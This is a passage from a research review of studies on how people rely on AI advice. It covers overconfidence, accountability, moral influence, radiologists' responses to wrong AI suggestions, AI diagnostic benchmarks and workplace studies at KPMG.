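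Willingness to think may also change as people use AI. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, ran randomised trials with 1,222 people on tasks such as arithmetic and reading comprehension. After about ten minutes of AI help, participants who lost access to it did worse and gave up more often than people who had never had it. If a survey finds that heavy users are less willing to think, this may therefore be an effect of their AI use as well as a cause of it.

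### Judging one's own answer

A person deciding whether to accept advice also has to judge how likely she is to be right without it. In *Knowing About Knowing*, 249 people answered difficult logic questions before and after seeing advice from a system that was right on four questions out of six. They then estimated their final scores.

| Self-assessment | RAIR | RSR | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
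| Overestimated their score | 0.27 | 0.27 | 45% |
| Estimated it correctly | 0.58 | 0.41 | 61% |
| Underestimated it | 0.65 | 0.67 | 72% |

The paper concludes that people who overestimate themselves under-rely on AI. These participants did reject far more correct advice than the others, but they also gave up most of their own correct answers when the system disagreed, which overconfidence alone would not explain. They seem to have been poor at judging disagreements with the system, both when it was right and when it was wrong.

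Part of the result also comes from how the study measured overestimation. Suppose two people each guess that they got four questions right. One accepts good advice, scores five and counts as underestimating herself, while the other rejects it, scores three and counts as overestimating herself. Only their reliance on the advice put them in different groups. A better test would measure overestimation on separate questions, answered without AI.

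The same difficulty affects the experiment's tutorial, which showed people their mistakes and explained the right answers. Afterwards, accuracy among those who had underestimated themselves fell from 73% to 55%, while those who had overestimated themselves improved slightly. The paper suggests that the tutorial made the first group overconfident or put them off the AI. But people who do unusually well on six questions tend to do worse on the next six anyway, and people who do badly tend to improve. The comparison had no matching group without the tutorial, so the tutorial's effect can't be separated from luck.

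Stated trust did not differ detectably among the three groups. It also barely changed after the tutorial (from 3.00 to 3.02 out of 5), even though people's estimates of their own scores became more accurate.

*Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch, 2025) found that people asked for AI advice less often when they were confident in their own planning and more often when they were confident in the AI. The 200 participants planned four events, such as a camping trip and a staff retreat, with optional advice written by GPT-4, which they asked for in 81% of cases.

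The researchers had removed one important step from each piece of advice. People who asked for advice included that step in 15% of their plans, compared with 30% for people who declined it. Neither kind of confidence predicted who would include it. But the plans made with advice covered 55% of the steps in a model answer, compared with 27% for those made without it. A single grade for each plan would not have shown both differences. Participants chose whether to ask for advice, so some of the difference may come from the kind of people who asked. In a second study, Colombatto and colleagues randomly assigned 300 people to receive advice or not, and found that seeing it raised people's confidence in both themselves and the AI.

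AI advice can also make people less willing to admit ignorance. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people. The researchers chose difficult questions on which the AI's advice was wrong, and participants could always decline to answer. Almost nobody with access to AI declined. They were right about a third as often as people without AI, but nearly twice as confident. Rewarding right answers and penalising wrong ones helped, though people with AI still declined much less often than those without it.

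People's confidence is therefore a poor guide to whether they are right. In the survey of weekly AI users, people who were confident in their own ability reported more critical thinking, but that confidence may have come partly from working with AI. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (Koch, 2026) reviews evidence that this happens. In the logic experiments by Fernandes and colleagues, AI raised participants' scores by about three points, but they overestimated those scores by about four. The weakest performers usually overestimate themselves most, but with AI this tendency shrank or disappeared, so strong performers no longer had much advantage in judging their own work. Koch also describes research by Ma and colleagues in which people whose self-confidence better matched their accuracy relied on AI more sensibly.

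### What a study of professionals would need

These experiments provide better evidence for the role of reasoning than the surveys do, but almost all the participants were lay people doing short tasks with little at stake. Shaw and Nave's puzzles required no expertise beyond reasoning. Someone who works out that the ball costs five cents has also caught the assistant's mistake, but a lawyer can't work out by reasoning alone whether a court has overturned a judgment.

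Suspicion is also more useful with an assistant that is wrong half the time than it would be with most real ones. The researchers dictated GPT-4o's answers to the puzzles, so it matters less that the model is now old. The kind of error they chose is a bigger problem, because professionals are more likely to face occasional mistakes in a long, mostly correct document than a wrong answer to every second question.

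A study of professionals would therefore need many more cases. Shaw and Nave's participants saw wrong answers on three or four of seven puzzles. A radiologist using a system that is wrong 5% of the time would have to read about 70 scans to see as many errors. The scans would need a known diagnosis, for example from later biopsies. She would also have to read a comparable set without AI so that researchers could separate her reasoning from her skill as a radiologist. Researchers should measure her reasoning with problems from outside medicine and ask her about trust before she sees any advice.

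To test the full claim, experiments would also need to measure technical knowledge and ethical competence, and to use a fairly large sample. Colombatto and colleagues calculated that they needed 193 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.2. That is more than four times the number of physicians in the Pakistani trial with planted errors.

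## Studies of ethical judgement and accountability

Ethics is the least-tested part of Kopyto and colleagues' claim, and researchers use the word "ethical" for four different things. For example, a nurse whose hospital uses software to rank patients by urgency may know the rules, such as a ban on pasting patients' names into a public chatbot. She may notice what is morally at stake when the software ranks a confused old man last. She may feel answerable for what happens to him while he waits. Or she may think the software itself deserves moral regard, and feel bad about being rude to it.

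Only the last of these has nothing to do with her competence, because it is an opinion about what kind of thing the software is. Someone who thinks of a chatbot as a calculator may check its answers more carefully than someone who thanks it. If a questionnaire combined regard for AI and a sense of responsibility into one score, that score would be as hard to interpret as scores from the mixed AI literacy scales.

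### Attitudes among nurses

Surveys of nurses and nursing students about ethics and AI, conducted by several research teams, suggest that knowing the rules and noticing a moral problem are fairly separate. For *Influences of Digital Literacy and Moral Sensitivity on Artificial Intelligence Ethics Awareness*, Yang (2024) surveyed 140 nursing students in South Korea. Their awareness of AI ethics had a correlation of only 0.27 with their moral sensitivity, roughly the tendency to notice moral issues. The two measures therefore shared about 7% of their variation.

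Nurses who are more aware of AI ethics also tend to view AI more favourably. *The role of digital literacy and ethical awareness in nurses’ acceptance* (Awad, Awad and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 350 nurses at an Egyptian hospital. Its ethics scale had 12 items on accountability, safety, transparency and justice. Its acceptance scale covered how useful and easy to use the nurses found AI, and whether they intended to use it. Scores on the two scales had a correlation of 0.35.

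But acceptance had a slightly stronger correlation with digital literacy (0.42), and the two competences correlated with each other at 0.46. These three figures are enough to estimate how strongly ethical awareness predicts acceptance among nurses with equal digital literacy:

$$\beta_{\text{ethics}} = \frac{0.35 - 0.42 \times 0.46}{1 - 0.46^2} \approx 0.20$$

The same calculation gives 0.33 for digital literacy. Awad and colleagues' own statistical model gives nearly equal coefficients, 0.28 for ethics and 0.29 for digital literacy. Neither result fits the idea that ethics matters instead of technical competence. However, digital literacy is only a rough substitute for technical knowledge of AI, because the scale covers skills such as operating computers, finding information and communicating online.

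*The effect of ethical sensitivity on artificial intelligence anxiety in nursing students* (Aydınlı, Uslusoy and Uzdil, 2026) found that, among 457 nursing students, those who were more ethically sensitive were also more anxious about AI. Sensitivity explained 8.9% of the variation in anxiety, a correlation of about 0.3. Perhaps people worry more about AI when they notice what is at stake, and less when they know the rules.

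Abuadas, Albikawi and Rayani (2025), in *The impact of an AI-focused ethics education program*, randomly assigned 115 nursing students to take a course in AI ethics or to go without it. Afterwards, the students who took the course scored about half a standard deviation higher than the others on moral sensitivity and 1.4 standard deviations higher on positive attitudes to AI. They were also more willing to use AI. Their negative attitudes to AI did not change significantly.

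Moral sensitivity can't plausibly account for most of that enthusiasm. Even if attitudes rose by a full standard deviation for each standard deviation of sensitivity, the course's effect on sensitivity would have raised them by only half a standard deviation. Something else about the course probably mattered more, perhaps hearing what AI could do for patients.

None of these four studies measured trust itself or tested whether anyone followed a wrong output, so it is unclear whether a nurse who accepts AI more readily after an ethics course uses it more wisely or only more often.

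### Making people answerable

Experiments on accountability measure behaviour more directly, because researchers can record what people check. The earliest used automation much simpler than a chatbot. *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes a simulated flight task in which 80 students responded to 100 events, such as a gauge entering its red zone. Half the students had an automated aid that announced events and told them what to do. It failed to announce six events and gave wrong instructions for six others.

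The students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges never were. On average, they still followed 3.9 of its six wrong instructions and missed 2.4 of the six events it didn't announce, while students without the aid missed 0.2. They underestimated the aid's reliability, putting it at about 82% when it was 94%, so doubting the system evidently wasn't enough to make them look at the gauges.

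The best evidence that feeling accountable can reduce automation errors comes from Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000). According to the summary in *Check the box!* (2023), people the researchers made accountable for their own overall performance verified the automated system's recommendations more often and made significantly better decisions.

A smaller experiment had a similar result. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 undergraduates did a simulated combat identification task with an aid that was 60% or 80% reliable. Students made more errors with the less reliable aid, but the researchers found no such difference among those they held accountable. If the researchers divided the students evenly, each of the four groups had only 13 people, so the experiment could easily have missed a real difference among the accountable students.

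*Check the box!* also reports its own hiring experiment. Ninety-three people, mostly students, used a dashboard to choose the best five of ten applicants for each of two jobs. For each job, the dashboard overrated two applicants and underrated one. Participants could discover the errors only by opening pages with more detail. One group read a warning that such systems make errors. Another read that European data protection law (the GDPR) required them to verify the assessment, and that they were responsible for the decision and would have to explain it afterwards.

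| | Basic instructions | Warned of errors | Told they were responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checked out of responsibility (1 to 5) | 2.64 | 2.70 | 3.50 |
| Most detailed pages opened, first job | 8.3 | 15.2 | 10.5 |
| Right choices out of five, first job | 4.10 | 4.39 | 4.16 |
| Right choices out of five, second job | 4.46 | 4.39 | 4.19 |
| Own rating of their decisions (1 to 5) | 3.72 | 4.26 | 4.16 |

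Only the warning about the system's errors significantly increased checking. Knowing that a system makes errors is basic technical knowledge, so this result makes it harder to contrast ethics with technical knowledge. But the warning also told people to check all relevant information, so they may just have been following that instruction.

The result for responsibility is less negative than it looks. People in the responsibility group opened about two more detailed pages than the control group, but the 95% confidence interval runs from four fewer to eight more, which includes an effect as large as the warning's. It's also unclear how responsible they felt. The question in the first row was whether they had checked because they felt responsible under the GDPR, and only this group had read about the GDPR. Also, no real applicant would lose a job because of a careless choice.

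*Check the box!* offers two further explanations. People in any experiment expect the researchers to evaluate them, so the control group may have felt accountable too. Earlier research also found that people perform better when they are held responsible for how they decide, but not when they are held responsible for the outcome.

The warned group opened nearly twice as many detailed pages but did not choose significantly better applicants. In the first job, the number of these pages a person opened correlated with right choices (0.49). If opening them had caused the better choices, the extra checking should have produced about 0.26 more right choices out of five. The actual gain was 0.29, too small to distinguish from chance with about 30 people in each group, and there was no gain in the second job. The experiment therefore can't show whether extra checking improves choices, but the warned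 participants thought it had, and they rated their own decisions significantly higher than the control group rated theirs.

### Showing people an AI's values

People may also use an AI system less because they see a moral problem with it. In *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks*, Gao, Meltzoff and colleagues (2026) asked 149 people in India and the United States to write two short texts on topics such as a favourite food or a request for leave. GPT-4o suggested how to continue their sentences. Before writing, some participants saw a chart of the AI's "values". The researchers had compiled it from the model's answers to 15 international survey questions on matters such as family, trust and religion.

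Participants who saw the chart took 23.8% of their text from the AI, compared with 36.4% for those who didn't. In two other versions, participants answered the survey questions themselves before they saw the AI's values, and one of these versions also compared the AI's values with their own. Neither version significantly reduced reliance on the AI.

Even the successful version needs replication, because the analysis treated 158 texts by 79 people as if each had a different author. If the amount of AI text a person used was correlated across their texts at above about 0.4, the result would not meet the researchers' threshold for significance.

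Gao and colleagues also come close to directly testing whether ethical competence is related to behaviour. Participants answered a short AI literacy questionnaire that included a seven-point ethics score. Among those who saw any version of the chart, each additional point was associated with about five percentage points less AI text. Scores for recognising AI and for using it often had no significant relation to reliance. But the ethics score covered awareness of AI's limitations, which is at least partly technical knowledge.

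Relying on AI less does not necessarily mean relying on it better. Gao and colleagues did not vary whether the suggestions were good or bad, and most suggestions were neutral towards the values in the chart, so participants who used less AI text were mostly not avoiding the bias they had read about. Their texts did resemble one another less, which is a benefit in personal writing but would not be in a medical record.

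### Moral judgement under influence

AI advice can change people's moral judgements. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023), in *ChatGPT’s inconsistent moral advice influences users’ judgment*, tested this with the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone sacrifices one person. In one version, this means diverting the trolley onto another track. In the other, it means pushing a stranger off a bridge to stop the trolley.

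Two weeks after ChatGPT's release, the researchers asked it several times whether such a sacrifice was right, and it sometimes argued for the sacrifice and sometimes against it. Each participant then read one of these answers before judging a dilemma. The advice shifted judgements in both versions of the dilemma and reversed the majority view in the bridge version. Knowing that the adviser was a chatbot made almost no difference to the advice's influence.

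Krügel and colleagues assigned the arguments at random and considered them well phrased but not particularly deep. That makes participants' shifts in judgement harder to defend than a change of mind prompted by a good argument. Most participants also didn't notice the influence. When asked, 80% said they would have judged the same way without the advice, but the judgements they thought they would have made still leaned towards the advice they had read.

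The analysis covers only the 767 of 1,851 participants who could correctly identify both their adviser and its advice. People who had ignored the advice were probably more likely to fail that test, so the advice may have had less influence across all the participants who saw it.

One figure from this experiment should worry anyone who measures ethical competence by questionnaire: 79% of participants considered themselves more ethical than the others.

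Future officers were also easy to sway, even after months of working with their adviser. In *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) had 62 US military cadets work with either a robot or a human assistant for three months. The cadets then had to choose how many soldiers and how many civilians to sacrifice in an imaginary war. The assistant first recommended minimising total deaths, which meant sacrificing civilians, and 30 cadets changed their answers. It then recommended minimising civilian deaths, and 28 of those 30 changed again. Sixteen returned to their original answers.

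About as many cadets changed their answers after advice from the robot (49%) as after advice from the human (48%). The study had no control group that reconsidered the dilemma without advice, so some cadets might have changed their answers anyway. Even so, the result suggests that people are not especially resistant to AI advice when making moral judgements.

ChatGPT has changed since Krügel and colleagues tested it. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* (2025) reports that its advice on the two trolley dilemmas became more utilitarian from one version to the next, meaning more in favour of sacrificing one person to save several. A more consistent adviser could push millions of users in the same direction.

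A recruiter who wonders whether a ranking is fair may ask the chatbot that produced it. If she adopts its answer, her ethical judgement is no longer an independent safeguard, much as Goldman's second source is not independent when it only repeats the first.

### Conscientious users who can't see the error

In the model of how errors get through, ethical competence makes people check more. The accountability experiments support part of that idea by showing that being answerable to someone can make people check more, at least in a simulated flight task. But a student who expects a researcher to question her has a reason to check whether or not she cares about anyone's welfare. None of these experiments measured people's moral sensitivity and then how often they checked when they didn't expect to be questioned. Professional duties to verify AI output also work partly through fear of sanctions,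 so a lawyer who complies may be acting out of prudence rather than ethics.

A sceptic could accept that conscience makes people check AI output but doubt that checking helps much if they can't recognise an error. A nurse who rereads every AI-calculated dose without knowing the correct one may miss errors, and she has less time for patients.

Worrying about mistakes might make a person easier to mislead. In *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas*, Ikeda (2024) reports two studies with 1,925 people. Those with a stronger fear of being wrong were more likely to be influenced by advice, whether it came from ChatGPT or an expert, and this was not related to their trust in AI. Fear of being wrong is different from concern for others, but a conscientious person may well have both.

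The sceptic is right about a nurse who works alone and only rereads the doses, but she can also look a dose up or ask a pharmacist. Suppose that ten of 100 doses are wrong, and that she would recognise three of the errors and a pharmacist eight. By passing the doses to the pharmacist, she saves five more patients from a wrong dose without learning any pharmacology. She only needs to know that she can't tell which doses are wrong.

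Ethical competence could therefore be valuable even in someone who is poor at finding errors, if it makes her admit what she doesn't know and ask despite the delay and embarrassment. It can't replace the pharmacist, who has limited time and must be able to recognise the wrong dose.

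## Subject expertise as a rival explanation

If a pharmacist recognises eight of ten wrong doses and a nurse recognises three, the pharmacist may know the doses better without reasoning any better. Someone watching them both would probably call the pharmacist the more critical thinker, because she questions the right numbers and gives good grounds for doubting them. Apparent reasoning competence in professionals may therefore be subject expertise.

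Suppose that scores on a reasoning test correlate at 0.5 with knowledge of medicine, which correlates at 0.6 with catching an AI system's errors. Even if reasoning has no direct effect on catching errors, the two will correlate at 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. Researchers can remove this correlation by comparing people with equal knowledge. But people who reason well probably learn more medicine, and the comparison would leave out this indirect effect of reasoning.

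Experiments with doctors control whether the advice is correct and compare doctors with more and less expertise, though they rarely measure reasoning. If expertise matters, wrong advice should mislead experts less. Experts might also reject more correct advice, since they are used to relying on their own judgement.

### Wrong advice about chest X-rays

Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021), in *Do as AI say*, gave eight chest X-ray cases to 138 radiologists and 127 doctors in internal or emergency medicine, who often look at such X-rays but have less training in reading them. Each case came with a suggested diagnosis, which was right in six and wrong in two. Some participants were told that the advice came from an AI system and others that it came from an experienced radiologist, though human experts had prepared all of it.

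About 28% of the radiologists accepted both wrong diagnoses and 28% rejected both. Among the other doctors, 42% accepted both and 17% rejected both. The rest of each group rejected one of the two, so the radiologists rejected about 50% of the wrong diagnoses and the other doctors about 38%.

The radiologists also seem to have accepted more of the right advice. Gaube and colleagues report that, compared with wrong advice, right advice improved performance by about 40% among radiologists and 38% among the other doctors. If these are percentage points, as the other figures suggest, radiologists accepted roughly 90% of the right diagnoses and the other doctors 75%. Expertise evidently didn't lead to under-reliance here. But doctors who rejected a wrong diagnosis counted as correct whatever they proposed instead, so the experiment measured how well they judged the advice, not how often patients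 would have received the right diagnosis.

Gaube and colleagues call doctors who accepted both wrong diagnoses "susceptible", but two cases are too few to show that some people are especially easy to mislead. If every radiologist had the same 50% chance of rejecting each wrong diagnosis, a quarter would accept both and a quarter would reject both, which is close to what happened. That may be why neither years of practice nor self-reported knowledge of AI predicted who was susceptible, so this result is only weak evidence that technical knowledge doesn't help.

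Radiologists rated the advice about half a point lower on a seven-point scale when they believed it came from AI. The rating combined trust with agreement, usefulness and willingness to consult the source again. Yet they judged the advice as accurately as colleagues who believed it came from a person. Their advantage over the other doctors therefore probably came from being better at reading X-rays, not from their lower opinion of AI.

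Wrong advice was especially damaging in two cases that required doctors to look behind the heart or at the tops of the lungs, where doctors often miss disease. A radiologist who knows about these blind spots will check them whatever the AI suggests. This check comes from ordinary knowledge of radiology, though a colleague might mistake it for healthy scepticism about AI.

### Experience matters most when the AI is wrong

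Dratsch and colleagues (2023) compared radiologists at three levels of experience. According to *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, 27 radiologists graded 50 mammograms using BI-RADS, the standard categories for breast imaging. They saw suggested grades they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

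| Experience | Correct grades when the suggestion was right | Correct grades when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made almost no difference when the AI's suggestions were right. When the suggestions were wrong, the most experienced radiologists were correct more than twice as often as the least experienced, though they still got over half of these mammograms wrong. A hospital that audited only the cases with right suggestions would have missed this difference. The most experienced radiologists did at least as well as the others on those cases, so again there is no sign that experts under-relied on the AI.

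This protection matters more when the system is wrong more often. With errors in 12 of 40 cases, the most experienced readers would score about ten points higher overall than the least experienced. If readers behaved the same way with a system that was wrong 5% of the time, the gap would be about four points.

In a smaller study of brain scans, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), false AI findings swayed less experienced readers but not the most experienced ones. Nine readers assessed 20 scans with and without AI. On scans where the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable without AI and 23% with it. The share fell from 60% to 47% for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63% for very experienced ones. Because each reader also worked without AI, the study shows more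 directly that the false findings changed people's minds. But if the researchers divided the readers evenly among the three groups, only three were very experienced.

A language model might be harder to resist, because it can make a wrong answer sound confident. *Augmentation or erosion?* considers this plausible but notes that the studies it reviewed did not test it directly. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026), trainee doctors in breast imaging saw wrong estimates of cancer risk from a language model. Their BI-RADS grades did not become significantly less accurate, but their patient management decisions did. In 19.4% of the cases they had graded correctly, they changed the patient's management to follow the wrong estimate.

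These trainees had enough subject knowledge to read the image. To protect the patient, they also had to notice that the estimate conflicted with their own grade and be willing to act on that grade. That leaves a role for reasoning, and perhaps for taking responsibility. But they may have known less about managing patients than about grading images, in which case they still lacked subject expertise. A comparison with senior radiologists, who should know both, would help separate these explanations.

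### Who gains overall

In *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024) studied who benefits from AI across right and wrong advice together. In their data, 140 radiologists estimated the probability of 15 findings on chest X-rays, from 0 to 100, with and without AI predictions. With AI, some radiologists' estimates were closer to the truth and others' were further from it.

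Years of experience, specialisation in chest imaging and previous use of AI tools did not reliably predict which radiologists improved. When Yu and colleagues combined the three, the group they expected to gain more improved by 0.07 points and the other group by 0.09. A perfect predictor would have separated radiologists who improved by 0.47 points on average from those who got worse by 0.36. The estimates for the two predicted groups each have a margin of error of about 0.3 points, so the study could have missed a moderate difference.

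Radiologists' skill without AI was also a poor predictor of how much AI helped them, when the researchers measured skill and improvement on different cases. When they used the same cases for both, less skilled radiologists falsely appeared to gain more, because some had only been unlucky the first time. The AI's accuracy mattered more than any of these traits. More accurate predictions helped radiologists more, and inaccurate ones made their estimates worse.

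This doesn't contradict the mammogram experiment. An experienced radiologist's accuracy drops less when the AI is wrong, but she also makes fewer mistakes for it to correct when it is right, so the two differences can cancel out in an average. Which one is larger will vary with the task and the system. The review *AI-Assisted Fracture Detection in Orthopedic and Trauma Imaging* (2026) does report the largest improvements among less experienced readers. *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer* (2025) found the same in several studies, but many of the studies it compared had only one reader at a given level of experience.

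Experts may gain little from advice because they are already accurate, rather than because they are stubborn. In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (2023), a follow-up to the experiment by Gaube and colleagues, the radiologists were already so accurate on most cases that advice could hardly improve their results.

Radiologists' accounts suggest that subject expertise also helps them acquire technical knowledge. In interviews for *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2026), radiologists described learning where their software tends to be wrong and rechecking those findings more carefully. They could learn this only because they recognised the failures. Yu and colleagues recorded whether radiologists had used AI tools at all, which is a much cruder measure of technical knowledge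 than whether they knew a particular tool's weaknesses.

The interviewees also said that highly experienced radiologists use AI mainly to confirm their own readings. This is sensible if they are usually right when they disagree with the AI.

### When the AI is the better diagnostician

Experts can no longer take for granted that they will outperform AI in every diagnostic task. The study behind Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence*, published in *Science* in October 2026, tested the diagnostic system MAI-DxO on 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The system diagnosed 83% of them correctly. Physicians diagnosed 36% correctly with textbooks and online references and 22% without, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark*. On a set of more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and physicians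 47%.

*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes how the simulation works in an earlier version of the study. The physician or the AI starts with a summary of two or three sentences, then asks questions and orders tests before committing to one diagnosis. A language model with access to the full case file reveals only what they ask for. Another model grades the diagnosis as correct if it would lead to largely the same care as the true one.

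The physicians worked without the AI, so the scores don't show how often they would have overruled it or with what result. They do limit how well overruling it could work. On the hard cases, the AI was wrong 17% of the time. In the best case for the physicians, they would have been right on all of those, which would account for 17 of their 36 percentage points. The AI and the physicians would then both have been right in 19% of cases, leaving 64% in which only the AI was right. Even a physician who never gave up a right answer (an RSR of 1) would do better than the AI alone only if:

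$$\text{RAIR} > 1 - \frac{17}{64} \approx 0.73$$

She would have to accept nearly three-quarters of the AI's corrections. If the physicians' mistakes were unrelated to the AI's, they would have been right in only about 6% of cases where the AI was wrong, and she would have to accept even more.

| Cases | AI | Physicians | RAIR needed in the physicians' best case | RAIR needed if mistakes are unrelated |
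|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very hard cases | 83% | 36% | 0.73 | 0.88 |
| Emergency cases | 80% | 47% | 0.62 | 0.78 |

Any real physician will sometimes give up a right answer, so she would need a higher RAIR than these figures. If her RAIR were only 0.30, like that of the lay people in the hotel-review experiment, she would do much worse than the system she was supervising.

Low trust, such as Ohmoto and colleagues found among experienced autism specialists, is therefore not in itself a sign of good judgement. Training doctors to use AI may not be enough either, since the physicians in Pakistan scored lower using a language model than the model did alone.

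A physician still has good reason to overrule the system when she has evidence it lacks, such as a test result that arrived after its diagnosis. A general feeling that a doctor ought to know better is a poor reason to overrule it if the system is right more than twice as often as she is.

### What the simulated cases leave out

In *AI vs doctors*, Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025) criticised the earlier version of the Microsoft study for testing only 21 generalists and denying them textbooks and help from colleagues. The 2026 study addresses part of this criticism. References raised the physicians' score by 14 points, but the AI was still 47 points ahead.

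However, the study did not include specialist teams. A generalist who suspects a rare blood disease would normally refer the patient to a haematologist. Outperforming the generalist doesn't show that the AI would outperform the haematologist, and the comparison with the haematologist is more important for judging the value of subject expertise.

The simulation also gives the physician and the AI access to the same written information. In a hospital, a doctor may notice that a patient looks much sicker than the test results suggest, or hear something from a relative that nobody enters in the record. Such observations could be some of the doctor's best reasons for overruling an AI system, but the simulation gives the doctor no chance to make them. Some of the evidence is also artificial, because the language model invented a plausible result whenever a physician or the AI ordered a test that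 the published case didn't mention. Nori and colleagues had physicians review 508 of the model's responses, and the physicians flagged only eight as potentially problematic.

Real cases have produced a similar result. epocrates' *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026) summarises another study in *Science*, in which OpenAI's o1 model outperformed physicians on several kinds of diagnostic task, including cases from a real emergency department. The AI's advantage is therefore unlikely to come only from how Microsoft built its simulation.

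Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Patients will interact with MAI-DxO, and researchers will compare its assessments with physicians' independent ones. That could show whether MAI-DxO or the physicians are right more often about real patients. To find out whether physicians know when to overrule the system, researchers would also have to show them its diagnoses and record which of their own diagnoses they change.

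## What professionals do with AI at work

In most of the experiments described so far, people judged individual answers, many of which the researchers had made wrong on purpose. At work, people usually give an AI system a larger task, revise what it produces and hand in one finished document. Researchers can estimate the person's contribution by comparing that document with one the AI produced alone.

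### Doing better than the AI alone

The accounting and consulting firm KPMG and the University of Texas at Austin made this comparison in a field study published in July 2026. The participants were 523 US employees of KPMG who had joined less than 18 months earlier. According to KPMG's *AI is redefining career success. Empower your talent to thrive*, experienced managers designed tasks that resembled the employees' normal work, such as analysing financial information, identifying risks and recommending actions. Each employee worked with an AI agent, a system that can carry out several steps of a task on its own. The researchers also had the AI complete each task alone.

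McCombs School of Business' *Shaping Early-Career Success in the Age of AI* compared every employee's report with the AI's own and found three groups. The last column covers critical thinking, AI literacy and knowledge of the field.

| Group | Share | Report compared with the AI's own | How they worked | Skills and knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Amplifiers" | 50.1% | Better | Framed the problem and refined the output over several rounds | High |
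| "Delegators" | 25.8% | About the same | Accepted the output with little scrutiny | Lowest |
| "Apprentices" | 24.1% | Worse | Criticised the output, often over irrelevant points | As high as the Amplifiers |

The people who improved on the AI's work and the people who made it worse had nearly identical scores for reasoning and AI literacy. HR Dive quotes the researchers' conclusion that the main difference "was how they worked with AI, not what they knew". On this evidence, reasoning was no better than AI literacy at predicting who would be in the top group rather than the bottom one, which weakens the case that one matters and the other doesn't.

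But "not what they knew" is too strong. The Delegators scored lowest on all three measures, so skills and knowledge were linked to whether people scrutinised the AI's work at all. Those who scrutinised it improved it about twice as often as they made it worse. The business school is more cautious in its own summary, where it says performance depends "just as much" on how people direct the AI as on what they know.

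A single correlation would not show this pattern. Suppose Delegators score half a standard deviation lower on critical thinking than the other two groups, and we grade each report 1 if it beats the AI's, 0 if it matches it and −1 if it falls short. The correlation between critical thinking and the grade would be only about 0.04. The least skilled people are in the middle of the results because they had a fairly good AI do their work. Reviewer B in the earlier example likewise did worse than someone who always deferred.

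There are other reasons to be careful with the result. KPMG had already selected these employees, so they probably differed less in critical thinking than the general public does, and a narrow range of scores makes any skill look less important. The researchers also used the sessions that produced the reports to judge how well people directed and questioned the AI. If they called a criticism misdirected partly because the report got worse, the explanation is nearly circular. Because an AI agent rarely writes the same report twice, some Apprentices may simply have started with a poor draft. Giving everyone new tasks would show whether people stay in the same group.

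KPMG also has a commercial interest in the conclusion. It advises clients on training their staff for AI, and in summer 2026 it launched a training programme for its own employees based on the Amplifiers' behaviour. The difference between the groups may be "coachable", as KPMG's AI transformation leader called it, but the study didn't coach any Apprentices to see whether their reports improved.

*Behaviors Behind High-Impact AI Use* (2026), an earlier study by KPMG and the university, analyzed 1.4 million interactions between AI and 2,597 users in the firm's back-office operations over eight months. Only about 5% of users consistently worked in what the researchers considered a sophisticated way, for instance by giving the AI examples, asking it to explain its reasoning and revising its answers repeatedly. If the July study is right that half of junior employees can improve on the AI's work,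 people evidently don't need to meet this standard to add something, though the two studies covered different staff. KPMG says technical know-how didn't distinguish the best users either. But the researchers identified these users by their prompts and patterns of use, so the analysis can't show whether they produced better work.

Neither study reports a measure of trust or ethical competence. They provide evidence about what improves finished work, which is only one of the three ways to interpret Kopyto and colleagues' claim.

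### A flaw in a finished-looking notebook

*Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma, Koedinger and colleagues, 2026) measured trust and observed people as they worked. The researchers gave 20 professionals at a large technology company 30 minutes to work on the same data-science task with the same AI agent, and asked them to think aloud. Five were data scientists, and the other 15 were split equally among designers, product managers and software engineers.

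The task came from a real hiring test. Participants had to build a model that predicts which employees will leave a company, and present it in a notebook, a document that combines code, results and explanation. The data did not record who had left, as the instructions stated, so participants had to invent a reasonable stand-in for that information.

If someone just pastes in the instructions, the agent makes a mistake called label leakage. For example, it might label everyone who works long hours and attends few meetings as a leaver, then use hours and meetings to predict who the leavers are. The resulting model appears to be more than 90% accurate, but only because it reproduces the agent's own rule. That accuracy doesn't measure how well the model predicts who will actually leave.

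Only 15 of the 20 notebooks got as far as a trained model, so only those could have had this flaw. Eleven of them did, and none of the people who submitted those 11 had noticed. Ma and colleagues divided participants into experts and novices by their self-rated experience and confidence in data science. Four of the six experts who trained a model had the flaw, as did seven of the nine novices. If one more expert had made the mistake, the experts would have had the higher error rate. However, the only two participants who recognised or deliberately avoided the problem were both experienced data scientists. The language model that the researchers used to help grade the notebooks sometimes missed the flaw too.

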